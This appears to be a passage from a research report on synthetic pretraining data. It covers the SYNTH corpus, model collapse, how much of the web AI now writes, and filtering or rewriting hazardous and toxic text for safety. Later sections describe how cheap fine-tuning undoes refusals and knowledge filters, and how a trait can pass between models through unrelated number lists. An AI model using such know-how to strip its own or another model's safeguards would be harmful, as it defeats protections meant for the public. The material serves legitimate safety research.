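| User | Expert, professional, informal reader |
| Result | Positive (80%), negative (10%), absurd (5%), ambiguous (5%) |
| Language | English and several others |
| Style (in a later part of the corpus) | Direct, indirect, oral |

Excluding languages, these lists allow 648 combinations. Random draws do not guarantee that a passage gets every combination, or even every pair of values, whereas a covering array would guarantee every pair. In 100 draws, for example, a passage has about a 57 per cent chance of getting at least one absurd question that asks for a comparison. Every pair should still appear many times across the whole corpus.

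A fifth of the queries require a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on questions with confident answers would learn to always answer. Web text has few examples of these responses, since people who don't know an answer rarely publish a page saying so.

The six axes describe queries, but SYNTH's subjects come from a list that encyclopaedia editors made for other reasons. The developers adjusted that list after looking at test results. By this report's definitions, the corpus's forms are designed and its content is mostly curated.

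### Where SYNTH's lead comes from

The developers trained three models with 600 million parameters each, identical except for their training text. Two trained on ordinary documents and could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the developers trained those two further on about 100 million tokens of conversations and exam questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | Extra training | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
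|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs from the web | Yes | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | No | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The SYNTH model led the two controls by 11 to 17 points, but the controls scored about the same as random guessing on the multiple-choice tests. The developers trained each model only once. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of about the same size, scored 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH model on multiple choice and 0.7 higher on open-ended tests, after training on more than 200 times as many tokens. But Niklaus and colleagues list Qwen3 among the models that used hundreds of billions of generated tokens in pretraining, so its scores do not show what ordinary text can achieve alone.

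Varied wording is a likely cause of part of the gap between SYNTH and Wikipedia on open-ended questions, although no experiment with SYNTH isolates it. SYNTH has more text about each fact, in more forms, and varied wording made facts much easier to retrieve in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented people. Covering more subjects can't explain SYNTH's lead, because the model trained on Wikipedia went through the whole English edition about 17 times, and SYNTH's seeds are a small selection from the same encyclopaedia.

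Some of the lead must also come from practice at the answer format. SYNTH consists largely of queries and answers, including a set of multiple-choice questions, so its model trained on the format for 158 billion tokens, compared with 100 million for the controls. The developers argue that format cannot be the only advantage, because the controls still trailed after their extra training. A better test would mix questions and answers into the controls' main training. The explicit reasoning mattered less, since without it SYNTH's score fell by only 0.4 points on multiple-choice tests and 2.3 on open-ended ones.

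Test format may matter a lot when comparing SYNTH with web text. In an outside evaluation, Niklaus and colleagues trained models on an earlier release of SYNTH and scored them by whether they assigned a high probability to the right answer after three examples, a method that suits ordinary text. SYNTH scored 10.0 and Cosmopedia 10.3, against 13.8 for DCLM, which is web text, though the runs were short, at 21 billion tokens. In its developers' own tests, which were set out as chats, SYNTH scored well above web text.

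The effect of distillation from stronger models is harder to separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied 133 million tokens of examples, and the models that wrote most of the corpus had 8 or 12 billion parameters and had already been trained on vast amounts of text. The facts in the answers come mainly from the seeds, but the choice of questions and the reasoning come from those models. SYNTH's total compute therefore includes some of the compute used to train them, as well as the compute used to generate the corpus. The SYNTH model took 843 hours of processor time to train, about as much as the controls, but generating the corpus took another 6,145. Dividing the generation time among the four models in the paper brings the total for the 600-million-parameter model to 2,379 hours, against roughly 1,000 for each control.

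The developers' ablations remove the reasoning or replace the whole corpus, so they don't show how much the designed variety contributes. A fairly simple experiment could measure this by keeping the same seeds and writers but replacing the six axes with one fixed prompt.

### What SYNTH leaves out

SYNTH's models do well on facts from the seed articles. When the 600-million-parameter model was asked about 500 subjects from those articles, 79 per cent of the statements that could be checked against the source article were correct, compared with 66 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. But SYNTH's models lag well behind on tests of broad knowledge, such as GeoBench and ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions.

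The clearest measure of the gap comes from 600 good-quality Wikipedia articles outside the seed collection. On these articles, the developers compared their largest model with OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token.

| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer (%) | Accuracy when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH model | In the seeds | 20 | 82 |
| SYNTH model | Not in the seeds | 67 | 62 |
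| OLMoE | In the seeds | 1 | 83 |
| OLMoE | Not in the seeds | 7 | 81 |

The SYNTH model's many refusals suggest that the queries aimed at refusals and corrections worked as intended, though the developers did not train a version without them for comparison. The model was still unreliable, since more than a third of the checkable statements in its remaining answers were wrong. OLMoE's developers did not have to guess which subjects people would ask about, and its attempted answers on the 600 unfamiliar subjects contained 10,581 correct statements, compared with 960 from the SYNTH model.

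Adding seeds can fill a gap that is known in advance. The SYNTH team applied the same method to telecommunications, using Wikipedia articles and about 90 million tokens of technical standards as seeds. Fine-tuning the 600-million-parameter model on the resulting text raised its accuracy on a telecommunications test from 41.6 to 56.7 per cent. An AI judge gave a version that used only the Wikipedia seeds 58.7 out of 100, and the version that also used the standards 67.8. Both versions were trained on generated text, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from what the new seeds covered.

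Tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to another program, is a gap in form. The base model never made such requests. After training on a mixture that included examples with seven controlled constraints, it scored 53.1 per cent on a standard test, while a small Google model built for the task scored 49.2 per cent.

### What developers disclose

Several technical reports from 2026 describe generated text in corpora much larger than SYNTH. The fullest account is of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model. Singh, Krauss and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI generated more than eight trillion tokens for the project. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten English web pages, one trillion were text in other languages and 0.8 trillion were code. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the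 generated text went into that mix once, it made up about two-fifths, but the report does not state the share. The report also does not compare the model with one trained without generated text, so the model's good benchmark scores are weak evidence for DatologyAI's method.

Other developers disclose the kinds of text but not the amounts:

- *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus of about 12.5 trillion tokens. Web documents are the largest part, and there are substantial amounts of generated questions and answers. About 70 per cent of the whole corpus comes from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets, which contain both web text and generated text.
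- The 8.2-trillion-token corpus in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) includes reasoning and agent data generated from seed texts, as well as passages written from a list of topics. It also draws on Nemotron for English web pages and code.
- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens with many kinds of generated code data, including summaries, tests, reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages.

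In these reports, generated text supplements web text. Much of it is rewriting, which adds forms that the web lacks but leaves most gaps in subject matter unfilled. Because several companies rely on Nemotron, a few prompts written at NVIDIA can influence their models. If those prompts produce text that overuses certain phrasings or regularly omits the same kind of detail, the models will share the fault, and comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

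## What is lost when models train on model output

A model that generates synthetic text was itself trained on an earlier corpus, and models trained on its text may generate part of the next one. Variety and accuracy can be lost at each step, and the losses can build up. This is usually called model collapse, although researchers define the term differently. The basic effect can occur without neural networks or language data.

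### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

Suppose somebody measures the heights of 100 people, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits a second curve to those, and carries on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit takes the variance to be the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so each fit comes out too narrow on average. After k rounds with n samples each, the expected variance is

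E[σ_k²] = σ₀² (1 − 1/n)^k

With n at 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this bias, so the expected variance stays constant. Even so, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run. Gambling shows how both can be true. If a stake grows or shrinks by half with equal probability, its average value stays the same, but one gain and one loss leave only 75 per cent of it. After many bets, most gamblers have almost nothing, while a few enormous wins keep the average unchanged. Similarly, a typical run with the corrected fit and 100 samples loses nearly two-thirds of its variance after 100 rounds.

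Suresh and colleagues also found that the time to collapse grows in proportion to n, the number of samples per round. With a million samples, the same loss would take about a million rounds. Language models train on trillions of tokens and have gone through only a handful of generations, so this effect can hardly harm them overall, but it matters for the parts of a corpus with very few examples.

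### How rare words disappear

Suppose a word appears three times in a corpus, and a model learns the frequency of every word perfectly. The model then writes a new corpus of the same length. The word will appear three times on average, but it has a chance of e⁻³, or about 5 per cent, of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model never sees the word and can't write it, so the loss is permanent.

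If a word appeared λ times in the original corpus, the formula from Suresh and colleagues gives the probability that it has vanished after k rounds as approximately

exp(−λ g_k)

where g₁ = 1 and each later value is g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). The table gives the results in per cent.

| Appearances in the original | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 73 | 84 |
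| 3 | 5 | 39 | 60 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

These figures assume a perfect learner that samples faithfully. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe two other sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of.

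The way developers sample text from a model can make the loss worse. They often use a low temperature, which makes likely options even more likely. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If a model would use one spelling 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.3 cuts the second to about 0.07 per cent in a single round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that small language models trained on their own output got worse faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

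### A language model trained on its own text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on similar articles from 115 to 34. They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced a dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process over several generations.

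The later models predicted real articles less well. They wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned high probability, which is the narrowing seen in the bell curve. But they also wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced, because errors had built up. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture and the second with a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. After five generations of training on model output, the continuation was about something translated into more than 100 languages.

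In this version of the experiment, each generation's output replaced all the earlier data. When the researchers instead kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly. They also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so tends to discard rare wording immediately. The experiment shows what can happen under fairly harsh conditions that few developers would choose for a real corpus.

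### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that data on the web accumulates, so a realistic experiment should add generated text to the old text instead of replacing it. They trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, had each model write a dataset of the same size, and trained the next model either on the new stories alone or on the new stories plus all earlier data. Loss rose steadily when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated.

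Accumulating data also gave the models more to train on. To check whether that explained the result, the researchers replaced the old stories with increasingly large sets of new ones, and the models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic too, but it still protected the later models because it stayed in the training set.

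A simple regression model shows why keeping old data helps. If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and round i adds error proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves related results for regression and bell curves, in which models collapse unless the data grows fast enough or remains available.

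A model can still lose detail when its error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but seemed to no longer include details such as glasses.

None of these experiments added new human data after the start, as a real web crawl does. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a bell curve fitted to a growing pool in which nobody can tell real samples from generated ones. In round t, n_t new samples arrive, and a share α_t of them comes from the latest fitted curve. They prove that the fit approaches the true curve if, and only if,

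Σ_t (1 − α_t) n_t / N_(t+1) = ∞

where N_(t+1) is the size of the pool after the new samples arrive. Each term is the fraction of the pool that consists of fresh real data. Any fixed share of real data satisfies the condition, even 1 per cent. With batches of equal size, a real share that shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t also satisfies it, but one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t does not.

However, the fit may need an impractical amount of data to converge. If less than half of each batch is generated, halving the squared error in the estimated mean takes about twice as much data, as with purely real samples. It takes four times as much when 75 per cent is generated, 32 times as much at 90 per cent, and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 per cent. Turgeman and Tirer saw broadly the same ordering when they repeatedly trained an image generator on a mixture of photographs and its own pictures.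 But when a large share of the pictures were generated, quality eventually stopped improving, which the theory does not predict.

### A floor that more data cannot lower

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result. They found that any fixed share of synthetic data, however small, can eventually stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, an effect they called strong model collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) shows how this happens when a model trains step by step on shuffled real and synthetic examples.

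Suppose the true rule is to multiply the input by 2, but the synthetic examples come from a model that multiplies by 1.5. If 20 per cent of the data is synthetic, the fitted multiplier approaches 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5, or 1.9. A hundred times more data in the same proportions would bring it closer to 1.9 rather than 2. In general, the remaining error is proportional to p²δ², where p is the synthetic share and δ is the difference between the two rules. Li and Zou also find that a larger model can make the damage from mixing worse.

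This floor disappears if the model learns from the synthetic examples first and the real ones afterwards, because the real data gradually corrects the earlier mistake. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and there is only enough real data to close half of the gap to 2. Real data alone takes it to 1. If the model first learns a multiplier of 1.5 from the synthetic examples, the same real data takes it to 1.75. But if the synthetic rule multiplied by −3, the model would finish at −0.5, worse than with real data alone.

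The conflicting results come from different assumptions:

| Work | How the data is used | Source of the generated data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Generated data replaces all earlier data | The previous model | Variety shrinks and errors build up |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Generated data joins the earlier data | Each model in turn | Error stays bounded in theory |
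| Turgeman and Tirer | New real and generated data join the pool | The latest model | Error approaches zero, sometimes very slowly |
| Li and Zou, mixed | One run on a shuffled mixture | A fixed source with a lasting bias | Error stops falling above zero |
| Li and Zou, in two stages | Generated data first, then real data | A fixed source with a lasting bias | Error can approach zero |

Turgeman and Tirer's generator improves because every round refits it to a pool that includes new real data. The source of synthetic text in Li and Zou's mixed training never improves, so its bias remains however much text it produces. Neither result rules out a benefit when data is limited, such as the faster training that Kang and colleagues got from a mixture that was one-third rephrased text. A small lasting bias matters little while the error from having too few examples is much larger.

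Some of the disagreement about collapse is only about its definition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing, while Turgeman and Tirer consider it avoided only if the fit approaches the truth. Both groups find that error stays bounded when data accumulates without any new real samples, which avoids collapse under the first definition but not the second. Strong model collapse can occur in a single generation. In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in use. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites their argument that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training.

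### How much of the web models have written

The theory is a reason to measure how much new web text comes from models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They used crawls from before 2022 to measure how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and labelled test sets to measure how often they miss generated text. After correcting for both errors, they estimate that 24 per cent of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited writing in August 2026. The share had risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

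The estimated share varied widely. It was 33 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was about 30 per cent on .com sites and 6 per cent on .gov and .edu sites. The least central sites, those with the fewest important links to them, had more than twice the share of the most central ones.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center report, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a much lower figure. Using one of the same detectors, they found signs of AI authorship in 10 per cent of English-language pages from July 2026. They did not correct for AI-written pages that the detector missed, but that explains only part of the gap. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 13 per cent if the detector caught 72 per cent of AI text, and 18 per cent if it caught half. Visokay and colleagues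 also left out very short pages and appear to have used a more sensitive threshold, which would pick up more lightly edited text. The estimated share for English pages therefore depends heavily on how much a model must have edited a page for it to count as AI-written.

Signs of AI authorship are more common among new pages, and that share is more relevant to a developer adding to an old corpus. Bestvater and colleagues found such signs in 35 per cent of pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and Pew Research Center cautions that these are not a random sample. However, it cites a separate study that also found 35 per cent among newly published websites.

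That share is below the one-half at which learning starts to slow in Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve example, though it may not stay below that level for long. Their threshold is only a rough guide to the web, where many different models write the text and people choose what to publish. Developers also still have the crawls from before 2022. So far there is no sign of a general decline, since the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than before. But that loss is an average over one kind of text, and any decline should appear first in rare material.

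A quality filter may raise or lower the machine-written share of a corpus. DCLM's classifier, for instance, was trained partly on OpenHermes-2.5, much of which GPT-4 wrote, so it may favour pages written in a similar way.

### Habits that pass between models

Text from models also carries their habits of style. Bestvater and colleagues compared recent pages with those from 2023 and found about twice as many em dashes and 63 per cent more Oxford commas in the recent ones. Words that chatbots tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "testament", appeared more than twice as often. Any model trained on these pages can pick up the same habits, whichever company built it.

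A model can pass a trait to another model through seemingly unrelated text. In a 2025 paper on subliminal learning, Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named owls much more often when asked for a favourite animal. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models. This is probably because the lists contain faint patterns tied to the first model's parameters, which affect a second model in the same way only if it started from similar parameters.

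These experiments used fine-tuning on text from a single model, so the effect could be much weaker in a mixed pretraining corpus. The effect gives developers a reason to be careful when the generator and the new model share a base, because a filter for unwanted content would find nothing in the text to remove.

Repeated training on generated text can also make data more regular. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive networks trained on each other's output can settle on structured data instead of degrading. The theory covers only simplified networks, but it suggests that the same process could preserve general rules while removing exceptions. This would be useful for some purposes but harmful for a corpus meant to record how people write.

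### When coverage rises and knowledge does not

When designers use a model to fill gaps in a corpus, they ask for text where real text is scarce, and the model's own training data was probably scarce there too. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that generated content tends to leave out rare content from the original data. The generated text can be fluent but repetitive or wrong, and a simple count will still show the gap as filled.

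Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, showed this with small pictures of clothing. They trained an image generator on a mixture of real pictures and its own output, then repeated the process for six rounds. By the end, the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their proper share, even though a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the final pictures as bags.

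The researchers had added random noise to generated examples before reusing them. The noise pushed some pictures of other things across the classifier's boundary into the bag category, which kept the count up. It also made some typical bags less typical, removing what the category was supposed to contain.

In a simpler test with points on a plane, each new model trained on 128 points, of which 40 were fresh real ones. A rare group made up 5 per cent of the real data. With noise added to every generated point, 26 per cent of runs ended with less than half the proper share of typical rare points. The rare group as a whole seldom fell below half its proper share in tests with added noise.

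The same thing could happen with a dialect. FineWeb-Edu contains very little African American Language, so a designer might use a model to generate more of it. A model trained on few examples might have learned only the most conspicuous features and leave out "is" or "are" in nearly every sentence, whatever the subject or the speaker. Deas and colleagues' detector could count all of these documents as African American Language, which would greatly increase measured coverage. The detector already made many mistakes on ordinary web pages, even though nobody had generated those pages to match the features it detects.

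Another difficulty with small languages is that detectors of AI text work poorly in them. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught only 36 per cent of AI text in a multilingual test set. More than half of the non-English pages in their sample were in languages missing from all their test sets. Someone looking for human writing in such a language can't rely on software to separate it from machine-written pages.

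In the grid of shapes and colours, generating 100 pictures for each of the 16 empty cells would raise coverage from 50 to 100 per cent. Coverage would still be 100 per cent if all 100 green hearts were nearly identical, or if half of them were green circles. A better check is to collect a few real green hearts, keep them out of training, and test whether the generated ones helped the model recognise the real ones.

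### Where new information can come from

Checking the output can reduce the damage. Suppose a generator answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, and a checker passes 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. About 93 per cent of the answers that pass will be correct. Under Li and Zou's formula, checking lowers the floor by bringing the synthetic source closer to the truth.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues trained models on model output for two tasks, computing eigenvalues of matrices and summarising news. Training on unchecked output made models worse at both, but selecting the output with a verifier could prevent this, even when the verifier was imperfect. The result is compatible with strong model collapse, which concerns synthetic data with a fixed bias that nobody has removed.

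A checker that selects model output for training needs information that the generator lacks, such as the result of running generated code. A second copy of the generator may approve the generator's mistakes. Selection can also shift a corpus towards whatever the checker favours. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites work in which choosing outputs with a reward model, which scores text by how much people are likely to prefer it, turned repeated training into a form of optimisation for those preferences.

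A checker with a mild bias can therefore remove a rare style quite quickly. Suppose 10 per cent of good answers use an unusual style, and the checker passes 50 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. If each round's selected answers replace the earlier data, the unusual style falls to about 6 per cent after one round and 0.6 per cent after five. The checker also cannot add answers that the generator never writes, because it only selects from the generator's output.

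A source document can also limit what the generator invents. Yu and Xiong trained their rephraser to keep each rewrite within 1.25 times the length of the original, which discourages additions. They compared it with ProX, a stricter method in which a model may only issue editing commands, such as deleting or normalising text. With a test model of 2.8 billion parameters, ProX improved on filtered web text by about a quarter as much as their rephraser did. Such editing is safe but adds little, because it cannot put a page into a new form.

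Simulators and measurements can fill gaps in training data more reliably than model output can, because they add information from outside the model. The physics calculations behind atomic datasets have errors too, but those errors do not grow just because the network has seen few similar arrangements of atoms.

A model can't calculate what a letter in a little-recorded dialect should contain, so speakers have to supply the missing information by writing letters themselves or by correcting and rejecting the model's. Correcting letters takes less work than writing new ones, but speakers may not notice what the model left out, such as a joke or a form of address that only older speakers use.

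## Adding or removing text to change a model's behaviour

Developers would want to fill most of the gaps described so far, but some gaps are deliberate. A developer may delete text about weapons so that a model never learns the subject. Developers also add text, such as thousands of stories in which an AI system behaves well, hoping that the model will do the same.

### Leaving out hazardous knowledge

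Developers usually deal with dangerous questions after pretraining, by teaching the model to refuse. But the knowledge stays in the parameters, and anyone who can download the model can undo the refusals with a little further training. To try to avoid this, developers can filter the corpus so that the model doesn't learn the dangerous information during pretraining.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing text about areas of biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM's web corpus. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a specialist word list, leaving more than 90 per cent of the corpus untouched. One version of the filter deleted every flagged document. Another used a classifier in the last stage of training to keep flagged documents it judged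 harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

The researchers measured the loss of knowledge with public multiple-choice questions on harmless facts related to biological threats. A model can score 46 per cent on these questions by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

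Further training on Wikipedia text did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid an alternative method that scrambles how a finished model processes a subject. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, over ten times more than the alternative safeguards withstood.

However, filtering only affects what a model has stored. The filtered models could still answer correctly when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a search tool could make up for much of the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own models could benefit from this by giving only trusted users access to a restricted library.

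Adding false documents about the removed subject often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, even though its facts were wrong.

### Larger models and cheap recovery

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its already small margin over chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

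The classifier that did best on labelled examples did not make the best filter. Using it as a second check slightly raised the hazardous score. A language model had written the labelled examples, which may have been too different from real web pages.

Other companies have disclosed less. OpenAI's description of its open-weight model, quoted in Fortune (2025), mentions filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

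Filtering seems to have a larger effect as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared deleting whole documents with hiding only the medical words, such as a phrase about bacteria on a page about cheese. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 as much computation to predict medical text as well as the word-filtered model did, and about 1/30 as much to match the document-filtered model.

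In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They trained models with and without viral proteins, and scored each by the correlation between its ranking of mutations by effect and laboratory measurements. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23.

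The gaps in what the model learned were also narrow. Removing only some viral families left a 650-million-parameter model about as good at predicting the sequences of the others. Filtering is therefore precise, but a model will probably still be good at predicting the sequences of any family that the filter's designer overlooks.

Training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. They conclude that filtering is not durable, while O'Brien and colleagues emphasise that it lasts much longer than other safeguards. They can both be right, because filtering can be far harder to undo than other safeguards and still cost little to reverse. The cost estimates exclude the work of finding suitable data, which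 may be the greater obstacle in some fields.

Filtering is harder when useful and harmful skills overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems. It adds that models can sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of information, so larger models might need more extensive filtering.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues (2026) keep the hazardous text but train the model to store what it learns from that text in separate parameters. The developer can remove those parameters before releasing the model and keep a complete version for trusted users. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering. When only some of the hazardous text had labels, it removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did.

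### Toxic text as practice material

Abusive language is harder to remove by filtering because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that too little toxic text in the training data might even make a model harder to correct.

Their explanation starts with how networks represent concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal vectors, and there are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

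E_i = max_(j≠i) |v_i · v_j|

where v_i is the concept's direction, with length 1. If toxicity and informality were 30 degrees apart, for example, their overlap would be 0.87, and pushing a model away from toxicity would push it almost as far from informality. In a tiny network, a concept became less entangled when the researchers gave it more training examples.

They then trained language models with one billion parameters on C4, which was filtered with a block list of offensive words, and added posts from 4chan, a largely unmoderated forum. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, and they trained two models on each mixture. Classifiers detected toxicity from the models' internal vectors slightly better when 25 per cent of the training text came from 4chan than when none did.

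The table compares models trained on data containing 0 or 10 per cent 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts, and a lower score means less toxic output. Steering shifts the model's internal vectors away from the toxic direction as it generates text. DPO is a common method that trains a model further on preferred and rejected answers. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

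| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Loss, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
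| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Medium and strong steering also damaged its general predictions more, so comparing the two models at equal steering strength overstates its advantage. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 4chan model gave about the same toxicity and loss as strong steering of the clean one. The 4chan model's advantage is clearer on ToxiGen, and with DPO it is large on both tests, with almost no damage to general predictions.

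Steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10 per cent of the training text. The 4chan models also trained on more text in total, because the researchers kept the amount of C4 constant. Without correction, adding 4chan text only made the model worse, which matters if users can remove the correction.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) kept much of the harmful material but changed its form. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and warnings. For instance, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into essays on why such requests are harmful. They also inserted a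 warning token throughout the remaining unsafe text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure discards the continuations most likely to lead to that token.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them all to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them further on school mathematics. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded (%) |
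|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8 |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6 |
| With refusals added too | 25.1 |
| With moral essays added too | 20.0 |
| With warning tokens and the search procedure | 8.4 |

Before the mathematics training, nearly all the requests failed, whichever corpus the model had learned from. The mathematics training had nothing to do with safety, but it undid much of what the ordinary model had learned about refusing. Adding the warning tokens only after pretraining was much less effective, with about 30 per cent of requests succeeding.

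Maini and colleagues think the model trained only on the safest pages did worse because its training data contained no harmful material. That corpus was also smaller and less varied, which might explain part of the five-point difference. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests as a side effect, but its test of 300 such requests found no increase.

These results are broadly compatible with those of Li and colleagues. In both studies, the model trained without harmful text was harder to make safe than one trained on some in a suitable form. But the studies measured different things: one scored how toxic a model's language was, and the other how readily it helped with harmful requests. To learn whether raw or rewritten text works better, someone would have to train one copy of a model on raw pages and another on rewritten versions of the same pages,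 then give both copies the same later training.

When the goal is instead to filter out dangerous knowledge, missing examples may even help a model learn to refuse. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models trained with medical words hidden refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to detect that a subject is unfamiliar, whereas recognising abuse requires judging familiar words in context. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

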